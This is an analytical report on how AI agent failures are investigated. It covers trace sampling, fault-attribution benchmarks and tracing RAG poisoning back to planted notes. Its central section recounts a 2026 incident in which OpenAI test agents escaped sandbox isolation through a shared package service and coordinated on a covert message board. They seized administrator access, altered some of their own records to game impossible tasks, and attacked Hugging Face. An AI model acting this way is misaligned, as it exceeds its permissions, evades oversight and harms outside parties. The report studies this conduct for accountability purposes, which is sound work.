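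Another approach is to diagnose first and discard afterwards. *UniSage* (2025) describes a sampler that looks for anomalies and their causes in the complete data stream, then uses the findings to decide what to store. At a 2.5% sampling rate, it kept 96.25% of the relevant logs but only 56.5% of the critical traces, so investigators have reason to search the ordinary logs when a trace is missing.

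All these results depend on faults that affect many requests. Gleaner's data had about 9,200 traces for each injected fault, so a 1% sample still contained about 92, whereas a single misdirected payment leaves only one trace before sampling.

Another difference is that the programs identify a service, which is useful when the fault could be in any of 45 services. For the purchasing assistant, a correct answer would often be "the model call", which would not show whether the model swapped two digits or followed a planted note.

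The need for normal traces probably carries over to agents. If the investigator can read the traces of last month's payments to the same supplier, and none of those contexts contains the note, the note looks much more suspicious. An operator that stores only failed runs can't make this comparison or use ordinary payments from the same day to check whether its replays are accurate.

### Naming the agent and naming the step

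Some systems divide a task among several AI agents, such as one that plans, one that browses the web and one that reads files. When such a system fails, an investigator wants to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When to test whether language models can identify both.

The dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. An algorithm generated all but one of the teams, and their runs lasted at most 10 steps. The other team, Magentic-One, was built by hand, and its runs lasted 5 to 130 steps. Three experts labelled each failure with a "decisive error", the earliest step at which correcting a mistake would have turned failure into success. The researchers then gave the complete transcripts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and tried three ways of searching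 them for the decisive error.

| Method | How the model read the transcript | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | It didn't | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | The whole transcript in one go | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | The whole transcript, then whichever half it judged to contain the error, and so on | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | One step at a time, stopping at the first error it saw | 32.1% | 14.2% |

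These figures are averages over the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the task. The best method for finding the agent did far better than chance, but the best method for finding the step beat a random guess by less than three percentage points. Reading everything at once was worse than guessing at finding the step.

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step. There are fewer agents than steps, so a guess is more likely to be right. An agent usually acts several times, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. In Magentic-One, the web-browsing agent also made more of the decisive errors than any other agent, so a model that simply tends to blame that agent will often be right.

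To name the step, the model has to work out which correction would have saved the run. A run may contain four mistakes, for example, where the team recovered from the first two and the third caused the fourth. The model also has to find the step in a long text. On Magentic-One's longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy.

An approximate answer may be good enough for a human investigator. On Magentic-One's runs, reading the whole log at once located the error to within five steps 43% of the time. That narrows the search to 11 steps, which saves a lot of work in a 100-step run but little in a 15-step one.

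The experts found the work hard as well. They spent about 84 hours on the 184 transcripts, or roughly 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Even with a complete transcript, they sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. An investigator who arrives months later may find that the page has changed.

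They then settled their disagreements by discussion. The labels are based on careful reading, so they are open to Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection that a reader can't reliably tell a cause from a coincidence without rerunning the agent. Some of the model's answers that were scored as wrong may have been defensible.

On Magentic-One, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, raised the step-by-step method's accuracy in finding the step from 7.9% to 13.8%, while DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, lowered it to 6.9%. Both models are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models, which would probably score higher. The gap between accuracy in finding the agent and accuracy in finding the step is more likely to last, because much of it comes from the task itself.

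Every correct answer in the test consists of one agent and one step, a more basic limit that better models would not remove. There is no way to answer that an outsider planted a document or that an engineer switched off approvals. Suppose a team of agents handled the invoice, and the payment agent copied the fraudster's account number from a note. "The payment agent, at step 7" might well count as correct, and a company could take it as proof of a model error. High accuracy on this dataset would therefore not show that a method can distinguish the three explanations of the wrong payment.

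The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three made many mistakes about individual runs but correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for most of Magentic-One's failures. A company could rely on such a count to decide which agent to improve, as long as the runs counted were a fair sample, but not to explain a particular loss.

The step-by-step method found the right step in 25.5% of the short runs when it was given the correct answer to the task, and in 15.3% when it was not. Having the correct answer gave no clear benefit on the longer runs. Someone investigating a wrong payment usually knows what the account number should have been, so the 25.5% figure may be the fairer comparison for a short run.

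### What complete transcripts reveal

The least complete record of an agent run is a single mark for success or failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* shows that this mark can be misleading. The paper examines results from 13 models on 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent has to help a simulated airline customer while following the airline's written policy. On average, the models passed 20.8% of the tasks on all five attempts.

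When the researchers read the transcripts together with the policy and the expected answers, they found that half of the tasks were flawed, so scores like these may not mean that the models are unreliable. In nine tasks, the expected answer contradicted the policy. In eight, the instructions were ambiguous. The other eight had faults in the database, a tool or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

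The average score on the 25 sound tasks was 40.0%. The flawed tasks must therefore have averaged about 1.6%, and they account for about 62% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Some models might have failed those tasks anyway. Still, anyone who saw only the scores would have blamed the models for many failures that faulty instructions, data or grading could explain. Missing records can bias an incident inquiry towards model error in the same way.

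Transcripts also showed failures that were not visible in the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy forbade. This comparison used only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The researchers also tested whether language models could find the flawed tasks by themselves. They gave two models the transcripts of failed runs, the policy, the answer key and a five-step procedure for deciding whether the task or the agent was at fault. The table compares the results with the researchers' manual review, which found 25 flawed tasks.

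| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flags that were right | Flawed tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| An earlier manual review at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The models missed very few flawed tasks, but they too often blamed the task when the agent was at fault. Between a quarter and a third of the tasks they flagged were sound. The models would be useful for a first pass, with a person checking each flag. The figures may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers started their manual review from a set of automated results.

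These models did much better than GPT-4o did on Who&When. They are newer, and judging whether a run broke a written rule is easier than finding the decisive error among dozens of steps. The two experiments can't show how much each difference contributed. But the result suggests that an investigator will get more from a language model by asking a specific question such as "Did the agent request a payment to an account that isn't on the invoice?" than by asking what went wrong.

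Even with complete records, the two manual reviews by human experts reached different verdicts on 9 of the 50 tasks. An investigator with partial records should expect more disagreement.

The second step of the models' procedure is to check the agent's actions against the written policy. That policy is outside the transcript, so the step is impossible if nobody saved the version that applied at the time. According to the log analysis paper, missing context of this kind (instructions, actions or outcomes) is the most common obstacle to the method. For the wrong payment, investigators would need the company's rule about which payments require approval, as it stood that day.

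### Tracing a bad answer to planted text

Who&When has no category for planted text, but other researchers have built tools to find it. RAGForensics, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts from a user's question and the wrong answer the user received. It is designed for the worst case, in which nobody knows how the attacker worked and the planted texts could be anywhere in the document store.

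RAGForensics checks only the texts that the system would retrieve for the question under investigation. Checking every document in a large store would be very slow and would wrongly flag too many harmless ones. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would produce about 1,000 false positives in a store of 100,000. If the system retrieves five texts at a time and the investigation needs three rounds, the same checker makes at most 15 checks and would wrongly flag a harmless text in about one investigation out of seven.

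RAGForensics doesn't need the original trace, which is a big advantage for investigators with poor records. The user who complained can supply the question and the answer, and the investigator can repeat the retrieval. An operator whose sampling discarded the trace of a bad answer could therefore still search for the planted text. Cui and Liu's approach, by contrast, depends on a log of the passages that the model received.

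The search needs the document store as it was at the time. If staff have deleted or changed the fraudster's note, the search finds nothing suspicious and stops, just as it would in a clean store.

The wording of the question also matters, because an attacker can write a text that the system retrieves only for a narrow set of questions, such as those that mention one supplier and a change of bank. If the user remembers the question only roughly, the repeated search may miss the text. The problem is worse for an agent, because software or the model itself often writes the search query, and the user never sees it. Redaction that masks the supplier's name in the stored query could also make the repeated search miss the text.

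An attacker who knows how the method works can also make the search stop too early. An instruction to "ignore the invoice and pay this account" is easy to flag, but a note saying "the supplier changed banks in March, new details below" looks like ordinary correspondence. If the checker accepts the note, the search ends with it still in the store. High accuracy against known attacks would therefore be only weak evidence of how well the method performs against an attacker who has studied it.

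### Removing parts of an agent's record

Few experiments outside the work on sampling delete parts of a record and measure how much this harms the diagnosis. The clearest example is the redaction test by Xu and colleagues, which showed that masking and deletion can hide a mismatch between two values. The test provides little evidence about how to tell a swapped digit from a planted note, because the researchers injected the faults into scripted workflows.

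In *Trace Sampling 2.0*, Wu (2025) tested a system that removes spans within each trace rather than discarding whole traces. It uses the source code to identify which spans matter for following the program's logic, and keeps those. On two open-source microservice applications, the system reduced the size of the traces by 81.2% but kept 98.1% of the faulty spans, and it improved the diagnosis of root causes by an average of 8.3%.

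This is encouraging for the ordinary code around a model. The source code could show, for example, that a memory lookup always precedes a payment, so a system like Wu's might keep both spans. But a language model's choice between two account numbers isn't written in the source code, so no analysis of the code can identify which sentence in the context will matter.

How the losses combine is still unknown. When a diagnosis depends on the trace of one payment, a 10% sample allows at most one correct diagnosis in ten. Redaction reduces that share by an unknown amount, and the diagnoser's mistakes reduce it further. Multiplying the published accuracy figures would be misleading because they come from different systems and different questions. Some diagnoses may still be possible after heavy losses, for example when the bank's ledger shows two swapped digits.

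It is also unclear whether diagnosers detect missing records. The diagnostic programs for microservices rank possible causes no matter how little data they have, and Who&When gives no credit for the answer "undetermined". Neither kind of test distinguishes a method that withholds a diagnosis when the evidence is insufficient from one that always names a cause.

A better experiment would start with complete records of several hundred failed agent runs. Researchers would cause some of the failures by planting a note or removing an approval step, and would collect the others from rare errors in otherwise sound runs. They would then sample and redact the records using common default settings and ask people and language models what caused each failure, with "undetermined" as an option. The most important result would be how often each group blamed the model when sampling or redaction had removed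 the planted note.

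## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They measured how incomplete their records were, and measured again when they received more. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and which records they lacked. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

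The agents were attempting tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. However, the sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages. Some of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. Agents with these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and on 8 July some of them began using Artifactory to leave messages for one another.

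About 1,200 agents used the main message board over the next five days. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on its servers and download four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

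Hugging Face ran its own investigation and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anybody had connected it with OpenAI's agents. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same third-party account.

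The link therefore came from identical values in the two companies' records. If either company had masked credentials and server names in its logs, or each had hashed them with its own key, the match would have been much harder to find. Hugging Face's records can show what the agents did but not why they did it, as with the bank's ledger in the invoice case.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. During their first visit, from 29 to 31 July, it added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board's 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. OpenAI said it had assembled the resulting set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the flaws the agents exploited. This method resembles a tail-sampling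 rule that keeps traces with errors.

The investigators could test this set because each message should exist in two places, on the board and in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack. OpenAI later repeated the test with a larger sample.

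For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address followed by "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were already in the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

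| Transcripts searched | Messages tested | Traced to an author in the set |
|---|---|---|
| About 285, chosen by signs of the intrusion | 15 about the attack, in the investigators' search | 3 |
| The same 285 | The same 15, in a more detailed search by OpenAI | 6 |
| The same 285 | About 300 about the attack, in OpenAI's search | 25% |
| About 1,300, including those that mention the board | 100 on any subject, in the investigators' search | 99, of which 93 to the exact step |

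Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval is 4% to 48% for three successes and 16% to 68% for six. OpenAI's larger sample narrows the range to about 20% to 30%. Wijk and colleagues describe the share as roughly 30% in their main text, because the search probably missed some authors.

Transcripts chosen for signs of the intrusion therefore lacked most of the messages about it, partly because the set was too small. About 700 agents joined the attack, so 285 transcripts could cover at most 41% of them, however well OpenAI chose. But nobody knew the number of attackers at that stage, and 285 long transcripts full of hacking could easily have looked complete.

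The final test included messages on any subject, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the rise from 25% to 99% is far too large for that difference to explain. The test found 99 authors in 100 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 94.6% to almost 100%. This is consistent with the investigators' estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

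However, both the final selection and the test depend on the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from the transcripts, and the test wouldn't reveal this. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The investigators found that estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully. They also found agents exchanging files through outside services.

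Other operators could test their records in the same way. In the invoice case, an investigator could take 100 payments from the bank's ledger and count how many have a complete trace. The test works only if the comparison record, here the ledger, is independent of the sampling that removed traces.

### Findings that needed the larger set

After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. The messages were terse and heavily abbreviated, which made them hard to understand without the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators could trace nearly any message to its author and see which agents read it and what those agents did next. They could then put the agents' large joint projects in order, sort messages by project, and fill gaps in the sequence of events.

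The larger set also let the investigators correct their reading of "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board. They had first taken it for a stage in one of the joint projects, but it was part of an agent's name. The agent that started the main board had named itself after its task, which involved a program called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer. A newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget adopted a similar name, received the first agent's notes, and then sent hundreds of assignments to others. The mistaken reading would have suggested that the agents shared a plan with phases, when much of the organisation came from the newer agent, which had taken over the first agent's work.

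The third visit also revealed that agents had altered some of the records in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements conflict unless OpenAI means logs other than the transcripts it gave the investigators.

This discovery probably depended on a more targeted search as well as more data. If alterations were as common in the earlier 285 transcripts as in the full set, about 20 of those transcripts contained them. An earlier search for deception missed them, and the investigators found the full extent of the alterations only after searching for this specific behaviour.

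### What the investigators still lacked

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run, but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example after running a command that prints the date. They assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced.

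To check this method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered easy cases. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and others near the start or end of a transcript may also be off by hours.

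The steps in a single transcript are in order even without timestamps, so an investigator can usually see whether an agent read a message before it acted. Timestamps matter more when comparing agents, for example to work out which of two agents discovered a technique and which copied it.

Some activity disappeared when containers, the isolated environments the agents worked in, reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's own context, but left its messages on the board. One agent later found messages it had written but had no record of sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. Other transcripts stop too early. In one case, a program that an agent had started was still posting to the board about three and a half hours after the transcript ended. The investigators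 believe they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The lost activity is clustered in time because resets came in waves, with two large ones late on 10 July and early on 11 July. The agents found their first way into Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 on 11 July, so the average loss of 3% to 4% may understate the loss in the most important hours. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, also stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, so they can't tell how those agents would have completed their tasks.

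OpenAI made its copy of the board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By then, agents had obtained administrator access to the system that stored the board and could have changed or deleted messages. The investigators found only failed attempts to do so and think substantial changes are unlikely, though a copy made a week earlier would have left less doubt.

The investigators couldn't query the research model behind 95% of the agents, so they couldn't run removal tests on those agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers had no access either. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it had run only a few of the agents, and replaying those would have revealed little about how the research model had behaved.

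### Relying on AI analysts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Even if each transcript were only that long, reading 1,300 of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided it free.

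These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned 10 cases, of which only three to six were real. The investigators checked what they could, but they did not notice some errors for a while and expect that others remain.

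The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they reviewed. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the write-up, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues worry that such summaries make the agents look better intentioned, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

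GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, so it may have misled the investigators on purpose. They noticed no specific case of lying but aren't confident they would have caught one. A model from another company could have rechecked a sample of the transcripts if OpenAI had been willing to let it read them.

Some findings depend more than others on the AI analysis. The number of messages on the board comes mainly from pattern matching, which anyone with the data could repeat. The count of about 700 attackers depends on a language model's classifications, but a great many of those would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that there were many attackers. Claims about why agents acted as they did are the least certain, because the AI analysts chose the examples and interpreted them.

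### Redaction of the evidence and of the report

OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing in the transcripts it supplied, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They lacked other material because OpenAI hadn't selected it, it fell outside the agreed dates, or the system had lost it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning text. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, which paraphrases most of the other reasoning it cites, in curly brackets. OpenAI also withheld some quantities, including the exact number of agents it launched, the size of their budgets and the number of container resets, and some details of how it trained and used the research model. The investigators state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important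 to their conclusions.

Readers therefore have weaker evidence than the investigators had. For example, the investigators first estimated that 7.5% was lost in resets. They consider that too high, but OpenAI removed their reasons for thinking so, and readers have to take the lower figure of 3% to 4% largely on trust. One piece of reasoning text is missing because it wasn't among the 30 excerpts and the investigators weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

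Other redactions did little harm. The report replaces exact budgets with words such as "large" and "small", so readers can still see why an agent with little budget left handed its work to one with plenty. It also replaces part of one coordinator's name with the same stand-in throughout, so readers can follow that agent from event to event. Both kinds of replacement, comparison facts and consistent pseudonyms, worked well in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

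### The warnings in OpenAI's own report

Nearly all of the investigators' transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's report covers events from the spring onward, including several occasions when staff saw part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents, asking for a missing file |
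| Late May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team observes an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents working on ExploitGym gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders trace this to an ExploitGym run that is using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
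| 4–6 July | The agents' activity makes Artifactory unavailable. Responders discover the administrator access, take the service offline and replace it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave messages and to reach the internet |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop ExploitGym and to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

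OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or of how significant the agents' communication was. But responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen one in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. This information evidently didn't reach those leaders.

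The investigators could check only a little of this. At their request, OpenAI gave them the transcript of the agent it believed to be the first to gain administrator access on 26 June. In it, the agent discovers a message board that other agents were already using, which supports OpenAI's claim that a board existed by then.

The repair in July made more of the early evidence unavailable to the investigators, because the replacement Artifactory started without any of the messages that agents had left on the earlier board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage, so a copy of those messages may survive, but the data that the investigators analysed didn't include it.

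### Whether the model's behaviour explains the attack

The two reports together rule out a one-off model error. About 700 agents took part over several days, and many produced reasoning text acknowledging that the attack was outside their task.

The likelihood that the model behaves like this is much harder to estimate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but withheld the exact number, so readers can't calculate what share of them joined the attack. The 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000 agents, and less than 1% if there were 80,000. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

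The figure of over 90% doesn't apply to agents in general, because the agents on the board were unusual. According to OpenAI, its version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI had given them more room to reason.

OpenAI's report gives more detail on where the behaviour came from. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded this. For instance, one agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no control for it. It gave itself full access to the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This is a plausible origin for the behaviour in July, but no outsider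 has checked it, because the independent investigation didn't cover training.

OpenAI also ran something close to a removal test, giving a model ExploitGym tasks with the system prompt and scaffold from its commercial products instead of the minimal ones it uses for research. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, so the result may not apply to the research model.

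The reports differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, based on the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI analysts found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. When the analysts had to pick one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or runs for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and most agents showed both interests, so the reports differ less than it first appears.

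### Messages from other agents as context

The messages on the board entered the context of every agent that read them. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The messages evidently influenced that agent's decision.

The timing also suggests that messages spread the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in it before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and posted the method. Participation then climbed quickly to more than 90%. However, the post both informed the other agents of the attack and gave them the means to carry it out, so the rise doesn't show whether they joined because they were persuaded or because they now had a working method.

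Direct orders seem to have mattered less. The AI analysts identified a direct assignment or division of labour as a reason for only 25 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and a wish to help other agents for 21. Some agents resisted, including one that decided another agent's uploads were malicious and stayed out of the attack.

The messages can't have been the original cause. The agent that started the main board didn't know that another board had appeared about five hours earlier, and it had already spent hours looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task when it asked for help. Its context therefore contained an impossible task and a shared service with weak isolation, but no encouragement from other agents.

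"Poisoned context" is an awkward label for these messages. The fraudster's note in the invoice case came from an outsider with a motive to deceive, whereas the agents writing and reading these messages were mostly copies of one model. The label would be fair for an agent that joined late, but it would hide that the model's own behaviour produced the messages. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and believes that this habit carried over to the improvised board.

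A removal test that started just before an agent first read the board could measure how much the messages mattered. The transcripts probably contain enough context for many such tests, but the investigators didn't have the model.

### Who answers for the decision to continue

The independent investigation can show very little about organisational control. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process and its planned repairs from the investigation, so readers have only the company's own account of these. The account is fairly credible where OpenAI admits mistakes, since a company has little reason to invent a warning that it failed to act on. It is weaker evidence that there were no other warnings.

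The advice given on 27 June is the clearest candidate for a control failure. Staff received an alert, investigated it and correctly identified what the agents were doing, but let the run continue. Two weeks later, other agents using the same kind of message board attacked Hugging Face. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, because the July agents were part of new runs and used a different flaw. But it might have led the company to deal with the message board before resuming its tests.

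OpenAI's report omits what the on-call staff knew, which rule they were supposed to follow, and whether anyone more senior reviewed the decision, so an outsider can't judge the advice. Under new rules described in the report, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who has the authority to stop a run. These changes suggest that the staff on duty in June had no clear rule for agents that coordinate in secret. If so, the procedure was more at fault than the person who gave the advice.

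OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that assessment after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the system may do worse on a new kind of behaviour. An earlier alert might not have prevented the attack, because the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it and nobody stopped the run.

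The evidence that would settle these questions includes anything the team wrote in late May and the approval to resume testing on 7 July.

### The dispute over the investigation's scope

Critics objected that OpenAI, the company under investigation, had set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators had seven agreed questions and couldn't ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The period they examined ended on 13 July, before agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Critics also pointed out that OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite such investigators again. Some called for such investigators to have the same access as official accident investigators.

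Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI apart from free computing. They admit that, while writing, they were aware their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and argue that OpenAI set a good precedent by involving them early and sharing more data when they asked. The admission is useful, but they don't say which judgement calls were affected, so readers can't allow for the influence.

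The history of the data supports both sides. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader records, but offered to go ahead without them if their report stated the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting the records would take substantial time. It later assembled a much fuller set and invited the investigators back, after its own test had confirmed that they had seen only about a quarter of the attack messages. This concession made the findings on the agents' behaviour much stronger, but the investigators depended on OpenAI's willingness to make it.

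The critics are more convincing about the investigation's scope than about the quality of its evidence. It was sensible for OpenAI to end the period on 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. But that doesn't justify excluding OpenAI's safeguards and its response to earlier warnings, which bear directly on why the attack was possible. The investigators got nearly all the transcripts relevant to their seven questions by going back to OpenAI twice, but none of those questions was about why the run of 27 June was allowed to continue.

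## Faults in deployed products and the records that explained them

When an AI product goes wrong, the public explanation usually comes from the company that runs it, and no outside investigator tests that explanation. Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft all gave such explanations in 2025. Outsiders could easily check some of their claims, but others depended on records that only the company held.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

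In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints apart from the normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic published these details on 17 September in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

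| Fault | Start | Models | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released on 4 September, fully in place on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No figure given | Change reversed on 2 September |
| Faulty selection of tokens | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | No figure given | Change reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

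The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to the company's load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally increased the number of misrouted requests by a large amount. The worst hour was on 31 August. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected was much smaller on Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

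These percentages understate how many people had a bad experience. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during the period. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, somebody who sent 50 requests would have had a 33% chance of at least one misrouted request if the errors were independent. The errors were clustered, however, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tend to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

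The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, or generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the underlying mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes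 and model configurations.

### Why the faults looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small share of misrouted requests would also be hard to detect from a test score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a test's 500 questions correctly. Chance alone moves that score by about 1.8 percentage points from one test to the next (one standard error). If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all those answers were wrong, the average score would fall by only 0.64 points. At 16%, it would fall by nearly 13 points, which would be easy to notice, but only if the test requests were routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults of this kind.

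The three faults also overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like routine maintenance. It had made two other harmful changes earlier that week, so even if engineers had compared dates carefully, they would have found several possible causes.

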